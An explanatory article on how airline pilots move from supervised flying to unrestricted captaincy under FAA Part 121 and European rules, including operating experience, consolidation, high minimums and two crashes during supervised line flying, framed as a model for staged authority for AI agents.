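# How airline pilots earn authority step by step, from supervised flying to captaincy, and what an equivalent would be for AI agents

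## What does a pilot need before flying passengers on an airliner?

Airline pilots gain authority in stages. In the United States, a pilot needs an airline licence and a separate qualification for the particular aircraft before flying passengers on an airliner. The pilot flies under supervision at first, then without a supervisor but with restrictions on difficult landings. Those restrictions later end, and eventually, often after years, the pilot may take command. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator, sets these steps mainly in Part 121 of its regulations, which covers scheduled airlines and other operators of large aircraft. European regulators follow a similar sequence, with different names for some of the steps.

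Companies that deploy AI agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools with limited human direction, have a similar problem. An agent may pass all its developer's tests and still encounter situations in real use that nobody tested. Airlines have dealt with this problem in human pilots for decades, and their regulators have had to set numerical requirements to address it.

### The two-pilot crew

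Two pilots sit at the controls of an airliner. The captain, whom the regulations call the pilot in command, is responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The first officer, or second in command, shares the flying but answers to the captain.

In flight, the captain has "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft, without limitation" over the other crew members, according to the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. Before departure, the captain shares authority with the aircraft dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground. The two are jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight, and the dispatcher must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely.

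Captains have even more discretion in an emergency that needs an immediate decision. They may take any action they consider necessary without asking permission first, and may depart from the airline's procedures, the weather limits and Part 121 itself as far as safety requires. They must keep air traffic control and the dispatcher informed, and must send the FAA a written report of any deviation within 10 days of returning to base. Some things remain off limits in normal flying. For example, a captain may not hand the controls to anyone outside the few groups of qualified pilots that Part 121 lists.

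On every flight, one pilot, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft directly or through the autopilot. The other, called the pilot monitoring, watches the instruments and the flight path, calls out anything wrong and assists. The captain can take either role. Crews usually swap roles from one flight to the next, so a first officer makes roughly half the landings. The pilot monitoring is legally required to carry out the monitoring tasks in the airline's manual. A captain who is monitoring remains in command and can take over the controls.

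Because of this swapping, a new first officer makes their first landing with passengers on board within the first few flights, rather than after years of watching.

### From 250 hours to 1,500

To fly for pay, a pilot first needs a commercial pilot certificate. The applicant must be at least 18, already hold a private certificate, and pass a knowledge test and then a practical test with an examiner. The normal minimum is 250 hours of flight time. Under Part 61, the licensing rules in the eCFR, those hours must include at least 100 in command, 50 of them on cross-country flights, and 20 hours of training in specified skills, half of it in flying by instruments alone.

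Even at this stage, pilots gain authority in steps. A commercial pilot may not carry paying passengers at night or on cross-country flights of more than 50 nautical miles until they earn an instrument rating, the qualification for flying in cloud.

Until 2013, a pilot needed only a commercial certificate with an instrument rating to fly as an airline first officer. Congress ordered a change in 2010, the year after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) now requires first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, as captains must. To get the standard certificate, a pilot must be at least 23 and have at least 1,500 hours of flight time.

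Those hours have a prescribed mix. The breakdown in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a guide to the regulations, runs as follows:

- 500 hours of cross-country flying;
- 100 hours at night;
- 75 hours on instruments, real or simulated;
- 250 hours as pilot in command, including 100 cross-country and 25 at night;
- 50 hours in the class of aircraft, which for an airline pilot means aircraft with more than one engine.

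Nothing on that list requires a jet, a second pilot or an airline. Many pilots collect most of the 1,500 hours by teaching beginners in small propeller aircraft. Whether hours of that kind make airline flying safer is disputed.

Some pilots can qualify with fewer flight hours. A restricted version of the certificate is available from age 21, and military-trained pilots can apply for it with 750 hours, according to the rule as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. FAA guidance for universities sets the minimum at 1,000 hours for graduates with a bachelor's degree in an aviation subject and 1,250 for those with a shorter aviation degree. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA argued Congress had not meant flight hours to be the only measure of readiness, and that education and other commercial flying counted too. Applicants for the restricted certificate take the same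 test, to the same standard, as other applicants.

A restricted certificate allows a pilot to serve as an airline first officer in a two-pilot crew, but not to command an airliner or serve on international and charter flights that need three or more pilots. The restriction ends when the pilot reaches the age and experience required for the full certificate.

In addition to logging flight hours, every applicant for the multi-engine certificate must complete a course with at least 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators before taking the knowledge test. The classroom hours include 8 on aerodynamics, 14 on airline operations and 6 on leadership, crew cooperation and safety culture. At least 6 of the simulator hours must be in an advanced device representing a turbine aircraft of 40,000 pounds or more, and must cover stalls, recovery from extreme pitch or bank angles, and bad weather.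 For pilots who logged their hours in a two-seat trainer, this may be their first experience with anything that handles like an airliner.

### Ground school, the simulator and the type rating

The airline then trains the pilot in its own way of working and on its own aircraft. Newly hired pilots start with basic indoctrination, normally 40 hours on their duties, the regulations and the company's manual. They then study the aircraft's engines, electrical and hydraulic systems, performance and limits, along with every normal and emergency procedure. The eCFR's *Subpart N—Training Program* requires at least 110 hours on the ground subjects for a jet if the pilot has done the pre-exam course, unless the FAA approves a reduction. New pilots also fight a fire, use an evacuation slide and operate the emergency exits.

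Flight training follows, almost always in a full flight simulator, a replica cockpit on a moving base with a projected outside view. There the pilot practises situations that would be too risky to practise in a real jet, including a full stall, loss of reliable airspeed readings, recovery from an upset, and a bounced landing. An airline that trained in the aircraft instead would have to give each new first officer at least 10 hours in the air. With an approved simulator course, that minimum no longer applies, and the pilot must show proficiency in the required manoeuvres.

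The last requirement is the type rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly one particular type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. Airline pilots often take one practical test for both their first type rating and their airline transport pilot certificate. The test is demanding and checks whether the pilot can handle that aircraft, including when parts of it fail. It covers preparation and preflight procedures, takeoffs and landings, in-flight manoeuvres, stall prevention, instrument procedures, emergencies and procedures after landing.

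Under Appendix H of the FAA's Part 121, reproduced by CustomsMobile, an airline may do all its pilot training and checking in the two highest grades of simulator, except for a few items that require a real aircraft. One is the walk-round inspection. Another is the line check, in which a check pilot, an experienced airline pilot approved to supervise and assess others, assesses a captain on an ordinary flight. The last is the early hours of airline flying, when a pilot first works under supervision and then consolidates newly learned skills.

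A newly rated pilot may therefore never have flown the actual aircraft. The examiner has watched the pilot fly a list of manoeuvres for a couple of hours, and in an airline's proficiency check may even give extra training on a failed item and have the pilot repeat it. A pass means the pilot reached the standard that day. The examiner has not seen the pilot handle a late departure, a busy foreign airport and worsening weather on one flight, and does not know how much of the skill will remain in three months. A first officer's test also does not establish fitness for command, because the examiner checks each pilot to the level required for the seat that pilot will occupy.

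To keep flying for an airline after earning the rating, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings on the type in the previous 90 days, in the aircraft or a suitable simulator. The pilot must also periodically pass a check or complete a simulator course.

Before their first working flight, newly hired pilots must also watch at least two complete airline flights from the observer's seat in the cockpit, a requirement that the FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* introduced in 2020. They then begin operating experience, their first hours on normal airline flights, with a check pilot supervising.

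### How landing minimums work

Several of the later limits concern landing in poor weather. An airliner descending through cloud follows an instrument approach, a published path to the runway that the crew can fly without looking outside. Landing minimums set the visibility required and how far down that path the crew may go before they must see the runway or its lights. On an ordinary precision approach, where a radio beam guides the descent, the minimums are usually a height of 200 feet above the runway and a visibility of half a mile.

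The two numbers are related because an aircraft at 200 feet on the normal three-degree slope is roughly half a mile from the start of the runway. A pilot who can see half a mile can therefore just about see where the runway begins, about 15 seconds before touchdown.

At that height, the pilot must decide whether to continue the landing. Under eCFR's *§ 91.175 Takeoff and landing under IFR* (instrument flight rules), an airliner's crew may continue only if the plane can descend normally to the touchdown zone, visibility from the cockpit is at least the prescribed minimum, and the crew can clearly see the runway, its markings or one of its lighting systems. If they can see only the approach lights, they may usually descend only to 100 feet. If any of the three conditions isn't met, or stops being met later, the crew must immediately climb away, which pilots call a missed approach.

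The height varies because the crew must use the highest of three figures: one for the approach, one for the aircraft's equipment, and one for the captain. The FAA uses the captain's figure to require better weather for inexperienced captains, a restriction pilots call "high minimums."

Under the rule in LegalFix's *§ 121.651*, a copy of the federal text, a crew may not normally begin the last part of an approach if the reported visibility is too low. The measurement must come from the National Weather Service or from a source that the Service or the FAA has approved. Many large airports have sensors beside the runway that estimate how far a pilot could see along it. This estimate, called the runway visual range, is given in feet, and 2,400 feet counts as half a mile. If this figure is available for the runway in use, it overrides the general airport report for a straight-in approach, under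 *Applicability of reported weather minimums*, another section of Part 121.

Flying's *Is a Ceiling Sealing?* explains that reported visibility, rather than the reported cloud ceiling, generally determines whether a crew may start or continue an approach. A crew can legally descend to 200 feet when cloud is reported at 100 feet, but they will most likely see nothing and climb away. Even when the reported visibility permits an approach, landing still depends on what the pilot sees.

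### The ladder from type rating to unrestricted captain

The table follows a newly hired first officer who later becomes a captain on the same type of jet. Its figures come from Part 121 in the eCFR, with the new captain's weather limits taken from *§ 121.652 Landing weather minimums*.

| Step | What the pilot may now do | Still withheld | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hire with a type rating | Watch airline flights from the observer's seat | Any flying with passengers | Two observed flights, then a start under a check pilot |
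| First officer in operating experience | Fly passengers under a check pilot's supervision | Flying with an ordinary captain | 25 hours, including at least four flights, two of them as pilot flying |
| New first officer | Fly with an ordinary captain | Takeoffs and landings at special airports and in listed poor conditions, unless the captain is a check pilot; flights with a captain who is also new to the type | 100 hours as first officer on the type; for the pairing limit, 75 hours on the type for either pilot |
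| Experienced first officer | Take off and land in those conditions too, if the captain agrees | Command | 1,000 hours as an airline first officer or in equivalent flying, a full airline transport pilot certificate, and upgrade training |
| Captain in operating experience | Perform a captain's duties under a check pilot | Final authority, which the check pilot keeps | Completion of the supervised flying, with an FAA inspector watching at least one flight |
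| New captain | Command passenger flights | Ordinary landing minimums; the captain must add 100 feet and half a mile | 100 hours in command of the type, or fewer with credit for landings if the captain has already commanded another type |
| Unrestricted captain | Land at the airline's ordinary minimums | Nothing on account of few hours on the type | No further step, but a line check every 12 months and a proficiency check or simulator course every six |

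## How does supervised line flying work?

A newly hired pilot must watch two of the airline's own Part 121 flights from the observer seat, with a working headset. The FAA lets airlines schedule these flights during or after the basic indoctrination course, as long as they come before operating experience. An airline whose aircraft have no observer seat can ask for an exception of up to 12 months but must propose another way to achieve the same aim. According to the eCFR, the requirement covers pilots who started indoctrination on or after April 27, 2022.

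During operating experience, the new first officer is one of the two pilots the aircraft is legally required to have. New flight attendants, by contrast, must be additional to the required crew during their five supervised hours.

Section 121.434 of Part 121 requires each required member of an airline crew to have operating experience on that type of aircraft and in that position, unless they are flying to gain that experience. A Boeing 737 first officer therefore needs supervision again after moving to the Airbus A320 or to the captain's seat of a 737. Before supervised flying begins, the pilot must have finished the ground and flight training and hold every certificate the seat requires. Simulator time does not count toward operating experience. If the aircraft is new to the airline, the pilot may count hours from proving flights, which test the airline's readiness to operate it, or from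 ferry flights, which only reposition it.

On supervised flights, the new pilot does ordinary airline work, with whatever weather, traffic and delays come with it. Airlines cannot use these flights to rehearse emergencies. Part 121 bars training and checking during airline operations, with a few exceptions such as the captain's line check, so a check pilot cannot cut an engine to see how the new pilot copes. The pilot has already practised engine failures in the simulator.

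### Why watching no longer counts

Until 1995, a first officer could earn these hours by watching another first officer from the observer seat. The FAA's *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995), issued after two crashes involving inexperienced crews, requires first officers to perform the duties themselves under a check pilot's supervision.

The FAA received two comments on this change, and both described passive observation as ineffective. One came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents and had made a recommendation on the subject after one of the crashes.

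The same principle applies to captains. The FAA's *N 8900.415*, a notice to its inspectors, cites a 2013 legal interpretation that pilots gain operating experience only by performing the duties of their position under a check pilot's supervision. The newer observation flights come before those hours and do not replace any of them.

### How many hours, and how many landings

The number of hours depends on the aircraft, the seat, and whether the pilot has already done the same job on a similar aircraft. The current figures in the eCFR are:

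| Aircraft | Pilot new to the job on this group of aircraft | Captain changing type | First officer changing type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston-engined propeller aircraft (Group I) | 15 hours | 10 hours, or 15 after a simulator course | 10 hours |
| Turboprops (Group I) | 20 hours | 12 hours, or 20 after a simulator course | 12 hours |
| Jets (Group II) | 25 hours | 25 hours | 15 hours |

The 1995 rule had the same figures. The lower numbers for captains of propeller aircraft have little practical effect, because a captain who trains in a full flight simulator must do the higher number, and by 1995 almost every airline's programme included simulator training.

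Hours alone would be a poor measure for long-haul pilots, because a new pilot could reach 25 hours in two flights of twelve and a half hours without making either landing. In 1995 the FAA therefore added the minimum of four operating cycles, or complete flights, with the new pilot flying at least two of them. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, supported the change for this reason, mentioning long-range flights in particular.

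Short-haul pilots have the opposite complaint, since they may make several landings in the time a long-haul crew takes to cross an ocean. After the four required cycles, the rule lets some of them replace one hour with each additional takeoff and landing, up to half the total. On jets, only captains who are changing type can do this, which can reduce their 25 hours to 12.5. First officers on jets and captains who are new to jets must fly all their required hours.

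Before 1995, all pilots could halve their supervised hours by making extra landings, and some airlines wanted to keep the option. The FAA replied that new captains needed time with the automated equipment in modern jets, and that first officers had more to do in cockpits designed for two people. Extra landings do little to help a pilot who is slow to reprogram the flight computer when air traffic control changes the route.

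The FAA does not let airlines negotiate these hours down as they can with classroom and simulator hours. The main exception is for closely related aircraft, where an airline can ask for fewer hours if it shows an equivalent level of safety.

The FAA expected the 1995 rule to cost $45.2 million over ten years, including $42.1 million for changes to captains' supervised operating experience. Captains moving between jets had previously needed 15 hours of this experience, and the FAA valued a jet check pilot's time at $127 an hour.

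### What the check pilot does

Check pilots have different levels of authority. The most senior can give every kind of check. Supervising operating experience requires only a lower level, and pilots at that level are normally working captains. The FAA reported in 1995 that they received no extra pay for this work.

The FAA first estimated that supervising every new first officer would cost $42.5 million, because it assumed that airlines would need highly paid senior examiners and would have to compensate the crews those examiners displaced. Once it clarified that an ordinary captain with a check pilot's approval could supervise these flights, it concluded that careful scheduling could avoid most of that cost. The check pilot would be the captain of the flight, with the new first officer in the other seat.

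It is less obvious who is in command when the trainee is a new captain. The trainee does a captain's work, such as deciding how much fuel to take or whether to divert, but the check pilot is legally the pilot in command and must sit at the other set of controls. If the two disagree about whether to continue an approach, the check pilot decides. The check pilot is assessing a colleague while commanding a flight with passengers aboard, and some crews have crashed during supervised flights.

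The rules are less strict for an experienced captain who is only changing aircraft type. The check pilot may move to the observer seat once the captain has made at least two takeoffs and landings in the new aircraft and the check pilot is satisfied that the captain is qualified to command it. The check pilot is still in command there but has no controls.

Section 121.434 doesn't list manoeuvres that the check pilot must see before signing. The 1995 rule added the requirement that the pilot complete the operating experience "satisfactorily", so a pilot with 25 hours in the logbook can still fall short. Pilots who learned the walk-round inspection from pictures must also inspect a real parked aircraft, inside and out, and the check pilot must certify that they can do it.

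Beyond that, the decision rests on the check pilot's judgement. For a first officer, the check pilot is in effect deciding whether an ordinary captain, who may never have supervised anyone, can safely fly with this person next week.

### Why an FAA inspector watches new captains

After a new captain completes initial or upgrade training, an FAA inspector must observe them on a flight that includes a takeoff and a landing. Captains who are only changing aircraft type are exempt, as the FAA clarified in an amendment it proposed in 1978.

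The requirement originally applied only where an airline trained its captains in simulators. Airlines that commented on the 1995 rule said the requirement was meant to validate that training. They argued that the training had since been proven, because tens of thousands of pilots had trained successfully in advanced simulators. They also complained that the FAA had too few inspectors, so trained captains had to wait for one. The Air Transport Association, which represented the large airlines, added that an inspector might see only the captain's first trip and might not be qualified on the aircraft.

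The FAA kept the requirement anyway and extended it to airlines that did not use simulators. It wanted to observe captains before they flew unsupervised, and to test the airline's training programme and the quality of its check pilots.

Several commenters, including American Airlines and the Regional Airline Association, proposed letting designated examiners or aircrew program designees observe when no inspector was free. The FAA's *Aircrew Program Designees (APD)* explains that aircrew program designees certify pilots within an airline's own qualification programme. The FAA refused because this "would not satisfy the purpose" of the observation. It did not elaborate, but its reasoning was probably that the flight is partly a test of the airline's training and checking, and an examiner who belongs to that system is poorly placed to judge it.

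The FAA later made exceptions. In January 2003 it allowed United Airlines to use a qualified check airman in place of an inspector, according to the FAA's *Petitions for Exemption; Dispositions of Petitions Issued* (2003). In May 2005 it gave JetBlue and World Airways similar permission and also let them use aircrew program designees, according to *Petitions for Exemption; Dispositions of Petitions Issued* (2005). The notices don't give reasons. The FAA may have come to trust the airlines' own observers, or it may just have been short of inspectors. The general rule still requires an FAA inspector.

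### Consolidation: 100 hours in 120 days

In 1995, the FAA estimated that the average airline pilot flew 60 to 70 hours a month. At that rate, a new jet pilot finishes the 25 supervised hours in under two weeks. The pilot may then fly with an ordinary captain, but must complete at least 100 hours of airline flying on the aircraft type, including the supervised hours, within 120 days of passing the test or proficiency check.

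The FAA calls this consolidation, in which pilots become more proficient in new skills by using them. It adopted the word with some reservation, because psychology textbooks use it for something that happens during learning or almost immediately after. Some commenters also found it odd to say that pilots become proficient after they have already passed a proficiency check, and the FAA changed its definition from "becomes proficient" to "increases proficiency".

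The deadline exists because of how airlines assign work. Pilots bid for monthly schedules, and the most senior get the best ones. The most junior often end up on reserve, on call to fill gaps, and may wait days or weeks for a flight. So the pilots who most needed practice could get the least of it, just when their new skills were most likely to fade. The FAA concluded that a pilot who did not fly soon after passing the test might lose proficiency.

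That concern shaped the details of the deadline. The 120 days start when the pilot completes any part of the flying portion of the practical test, so an airline that takes longer to finish the test loses some of them. Only airline flying counts toward the 100 hours. Landings cannot replace hours here, although United and the Air Transport Association argued that short-haul pilots consolidate their skills long before 100 hours.

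Airlines worried more about their schedules. Alaska Airlines warned that junior pilots would displace senior ones, and that unions would want compensation. ALPA thought it would be simpler to give new pilots regular schedules instead of putting them on reserve. It argued that this need not cost the airline more, because reserve pilots receive a guaranteed minimum salary anyway. The FAA predicted that 90 percent of pilots would finish in 120 days and the rest within 150. Horizon Air expected up to 20 percent of its pilots to miss the 120-day deadline.

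A pilot who is running late can get up to 30 more days. To qualify, the pilot must, by day 120, either complete refresher training or fly a supervised airline flight on which a check pilot finds the pilot's skills still adequate. Alaska Airlines saw no need for a final limit if check pilots kept confirming that the pilot was proficient, and another commenter proposed 180 days. The FAA kept the limit at 150 days. The NTSB wanted extensions only in extenuating circumstances.

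Refresher training is also required for a pilot who flies another of the airline's aircraft types before completing the 100 hours. Its length depends on what the pilot has forgotten, though the FAA assumed an average of three hours in its cost estimate. The agency suggested focusing on skills such as programming the flight management system and flying an approach with an engine out.

Under the eCFR, the FAA may also relax the 100-hour requirement for a new airline, a new aircraft type or a new crew base, where there may be too few experienced pilots. First officers who have consolidated on a type are also exempt from repeating the process when they become captains on it. ALPA opposed that exemption in 1995, arguing that the two jobs require different knowledge and skills and that a pilot might have flown something else in between. The FAA replied that these pilots already knew the aircraft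 and would still get operating experience in the new seat.

### When an airline signed off too early

The extension depends on someone observing the pilot near the deadline, and at least one airline tried to avoid this. John Vyhnalek, a 737 captain and check pilot, described the case in a letter attached to the FAA's *Request for legal interpretation of consolidation of knowledge and skills* (2018). Vyhnalek had supervised a new first officer's operating experience and then happened to fly with the same pilot on the first trip afterwards. More than two months later, the airline asked Vyhnalek to approve the 30-day extension based on those earlier flights.

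Vyhnalek refused, having "no idea" whether the first officer had kept the necessary skills. Soon after their last trip together, a family emergency had kept the first officer from flying for several weeks. The airline did have its local FAA inspector's approval to sign extensions at the end of operating experience, if that came more than 30 days after the proficiency check.

The FAA's lawyers agreed with Vyhnalek. They wrote that the check pilot has to assess the new pilot near the end of the 120 days, and that approving the extension earlier "would ignore the rule's purpose and the check pilot's responsibility." They also said that a pilot who runs out of time gets no credit for the hours flown, even if they have completed 80 of the 100, and must requalify through the airline's training programme.

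That is a severe penalty for missing a deadline by 20 hours, and the airline may have caused much of the delay. But the penalty does give the airline a strong reason to schedule enough flying for new pilots.

### Three landings in 90 days

The older rule requiring three takeoffs and landings every 90 days gives a new pilot only weak protection against lost skills. In one of the accidents behind the 1995 rule, the first officer had not flown for 39 days, well within the 90-day limit. Three landings also show little about how well a pilot can do the rest of the job.

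A pilot who misses the 90-day requirement must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires these to include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest minimum the airline may use on that kind of approach, and a landing to a full stop. In a simulator, the crew must fly as they would on a normal flight, without jumping straight back to the start of an approach. The check pilot may ask for more manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

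### Line flying under supervision in Europe

European airlines call the supervised stage "line flying under supervision". When the FAA compared its 1995 rule with the European code of the time, it found that the European requirements were similar but less specific. One European provision barred pilots who had started a conversion course from flying another aircraft type until they had finished or abandoned the course. The American rule similarly discourages switching aircraft during consolidation.

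The European Union's air operations regulation of 2012 kept that more flexible approach. Airlines set the minimum number of supervised flights or hours in their own manuals, taking into account the pilot's experience, the aircraft and the routes. The regulation itself sets some numbers. Pilots who earned their type rating entirely in a simulator must begin supervised line flying within 21 days of their skill test, or receive further training first. They make their first four takeoffs and landings with a type rating instructor in the other seat. First officers who are becoming captains must fly at least ten flights under supervision.

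The European approach lets an airline give a hesitant beginner far more supervised flying than a quick one, but it depends on the airline setting a sensible minimum. The American figure of 25 hours is cruder but easier to check. To keep skills from fading, the European deadline limits the wait before a simulator-trained pilot's first airline flight, while the American one requires the pilot to keep flying over the following months.

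## Why have airliners crashed while an instructor was supervising?

A supervising pilot can prevent an accident only by noticing a mistake and acting on it in time. Near Amsterdam in 2009 and at San Francisco in 2013, experienced captains acting as instructors noticed too late that their aircraft were flying dangerously slowly. Each cockpit also had a third pilot in the observer's seat.

In both cases the pilot at the controls had finished simulator training and was flying passengers under supervision. The hours below come from Lacagnina's *Mismanaged Descent* (2014) and *Automation at Odds* (2010), which summarize the official investigations.

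| Pilot | Total hours | Hours on the type | Role on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214, trainee captain | 9,684 | 33.5 | Flying, with eight supervised flights logged |
| Asiana 214, instructor | 12,307 | 3,208 | Monitoring and in command, on a first flight as instructor |
| Turkish Airlines 1951, first officer | 4,146 | 44 | Flying, on a 17th supervised flight |
| Turkish Airlines 1951, captain | about 17,000 | 10,885 | Monitoring, in command and instructing |
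| Turkish Airlines 1951, safety pilot | 2,126 | 720 | Watching for anything the other two missed |

### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people were seriously injured.

The trainee had already been a captain on the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. He was about halfway through the 20 supervised flights and 60 hours that Korean rules required on the 777, and had passed the 25 hours that the American rule requires of a captain changing to another jet. But he had only ever landed a real 777 with a full instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide the aircraft down to the runway, and that day the part that gives vertical guidance was out of service at San Francisco. He told investigators he was "very concerned" about landing manually, according to the Los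 Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was 'very stressful' before crash*.

The trouble began when air traffic control told the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The trainee entered this lower speed, and the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, so the aircraft descended too gently and drifted above the normal path. The instructor said, "This seems a little high." The trainee steepened the descent, but eased it again while the aircraft was still several hundred feet too high.

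The trainee then selected a different autopilot mode, expecting it to bring the aircraft down faster. Instead, the aircraft started to climb toward 3,000 feet, the altitude he had set less than a minute earlier in case they abandoned the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, the system that adjusts engine power, into a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed, but he thought it still did. He had not called out his change of autopilot mode, and the instructor was busy setting the flaps. None of the crew in the cockpit, including the first officer in the observer's seat, noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode.

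Asiana required its crews to have a stable approach by 500 feet, with the right speed, path, descent rate and engine power. At 500 feet, the speed had just dropped to the correct 137 knots and the aircraft was almost on the right path. But the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute rather than the appropriate 700 or so, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The crew should have climbed away without landing, which is called a go-around. Instead, the instructor told the trainee that they were on the glide path.

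The speed kept falling. NTSB investigator William Bramble told a safety conference that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the trainee at least 24, according to AeroSafety World, Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. At about 90 feet, the instructor called out "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward, but the aircraft could no longer climb away.

### How teaching blurred the two roles

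On an ordinary flight, the pilot flying selects the autopilot modes and announces them, and the pilot monitoring checks them. Bramble said that on Flight 214 the instructor initiated more actions than the pilot monitoring usually does, and the trainee was more deferential than the pilot flying usually is. This disrupted the routine of announcing and checking changes. Each pilot also believed the other was responsible for starting a go-around, possibly because Asiana's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority to do so.

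The instructor was also judging the trainee's performance. A row of four lights beside the runway shows pilots whether they are too high or too low, and all four look red when the plane is much too low. According to AeroSafety World, the trainee told investigators he was afraid that if he saw four reds, he would fail the flight or his supervisors would hear about it.

When the instructor said "It's low," the trainee pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. Fear of the fourth red light may have contributed to his reaction, although he also believed the autothrottle would hold the speed. A go-around would have been the safe choice, but a trainee worried about failing may be reluctant to admit that an approach has gone wrong.

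Earlier instructors had disagreed about the trainee. One thought his performance above average, and another remembered nothing unusual. A third said he prepared badly, monitored poorly and departed from several standard procedures. Lacagnina reports that this instructor had counselled him at length and worried that he was not taking the advice seriously, but was not overly concerned because the trainee still had more supervised flights to complete. Relying on later flights in this way passes the problem on to someone who may know less about it, though it is natural in a long training programme.

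### Who supervises a new instructor?

The instructor on Flight 214 had qualified for the role 24 days earlier. The captain who conducted his final check flight described him as calm, knowledgeable and skilled at instructing. The instructor and the trainee had never flown together before, according to MyNorthwest's *NTSB* (2013), a news report published three days after the crash.

The instructor lacked practice at supervising. According to *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the NTSB's public meeting on the crash, his simulator training as an instructor was very structured, and he had not supervised any trainees during his own operating experience in the role. He knew the 777 well, but he had never had to decide, on a real approach, whether a struggling trainee would recover without help. The NTSB concluded that the trainee on this flight needed more active coaching and that the instructor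 did not intervene in time. It listed inadequate supervision among the contributing factors, along with fatigue, poor training in visual approaches and automation that Boeing and Asiana had not explained well enough.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to Asiana, asked the airline to have a more experienced instructor supervise each new instructor during line training until the new one "demonstrates proficiency in the instructor role." The board reasoned that supervised practice would have made the instructor on the flight that crashed more aware of how unpredictable trainees can be on real flights.

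This would give instructors the supervised practice that new pilots already get, and it would have filled a clear gap at Asiana. But the pilot supervising in the Amsterdam accident was already an experienced instructor.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

On February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

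The first officer had joined the airline from the Turkish Air Force eight months earlier and had never flown to Schiphol. Turkish Airlines knew that teaching would take some of the captain's attention, so it put a safety pilot in the observer's seat for each trainee's first 20 supervised flights. After a progress check, the trainee flew another 20 with only the instructor.

The accident started with a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. The 737 has two. The autothrottle on this aircraft used the left one and would switch to the right one only if the system recognised a fault in the left. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that the left altimeter showed minus 8 feet during the approach, and the system accepted this reading as valid.

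The autothrottle therefore entered a mode that it normally uses below 27 feet, just before touchdown, and cut the engines to idle while the aircraft was still at about 2,000 feet. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked. It kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose further and further as the speed fell.

At first, nothing looked wrong to the crew. Air traffic control had turned them towards the runway late and kept them at 2,000 feet, so they had to join the glide path from above. This required them to descend and slow down at the same time, with the engines at idle. The cockpit display showed the word "RETARD", but it also shows that word when the autothrottle reduces power for a normal descent.

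The safety pilot mentioned the altimeter failure, and the captain acknowledged it. But the pilots had good reason to think the fault did not matter, because they were using the right-hand autopilot and neither their manuals nor their training covered the autothrottle's continued reliance on the left altimeter.

The late turn had also delayed their preparations. Turkish Airlines required crews to go around in poor visibility if they had not finished the landing checklist by 1,000 feet. This crew began the checklist at about 900 feet, and the captain told the first officer to take the items "one by one," which was sensible teaching but badly timed. The speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet, and nobody noticed for the next 24 seconds.

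The safety pilot was there to catch this kind of oversight, but he had started doing the crew's work himself. He relayed a message that the cabin was ready, and shortly before the stall warning he was telling the flight attendants to prepare for landing, as the captain had instructed. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that all three pilots were busy completing the checklist and no one was watching the speed and flight path.

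It is unclear how much authority the safety pilot felt he had. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, lists the lack of an airline procedure for the role as a contributing factor. But Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, quotes the airline's manual, which required the safety pilot to stay alert and report any irregularities. The captain also had to obey anyone who called for a go-around. However, the manual made the captain responsible for telling the safety pilot before the flight when to intervene, so the safety pilot took instructions from the person whose mistakes he was meant to catch. No record survives of what they agreed that morning.

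### A takeover that interrupted the recovery

At 460 feet the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control column to warn that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Within a second someone, probably the first officer, correctly pushed the control column and the thrust levers forward. The captain then called "I have" and took control.

The first officer apparently pushed the thrust levers only about halfway forward before letting go. The autothrottle was still on and pulled them back to idle, where they stayed for seven seconds. By the time the captain applied full power, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled. It needed 500 to 800 feet of height to recover and had no more than 450 feet when it stalled. Simulator tests showed that the crew could have saved the aircraft by applying full power immediately.

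The first officer, with 44 hours on the 737, may have been better prepared for this emergency than the captain, because he had recently practised responding to a stall warning for his type rating. European rules did not require experienced pilots to repeat that exercise, and the Dutch Safety Board noted that a captain like this one could go many years without practising it.

The Asiana instructor took over too late, but the Turkish Airlines captain's takeover also interrupted the trainee's correct response. The person taking over needs to know what the trainee is doing and what the automation will do when the trainee lets go.

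Dekker explains why instructors find it hard to time an intervention. An instructor who steps in early never learns whether the trainee would have solved the problem, and takes away the trainee's chance to learn. Waiting to be sure that the trainee won't solve it may leave too little height to recover. Most instructors therefore escalate gradually, first asking a question, then making a suggestion, then doing part of the task themselves and finally taking control.

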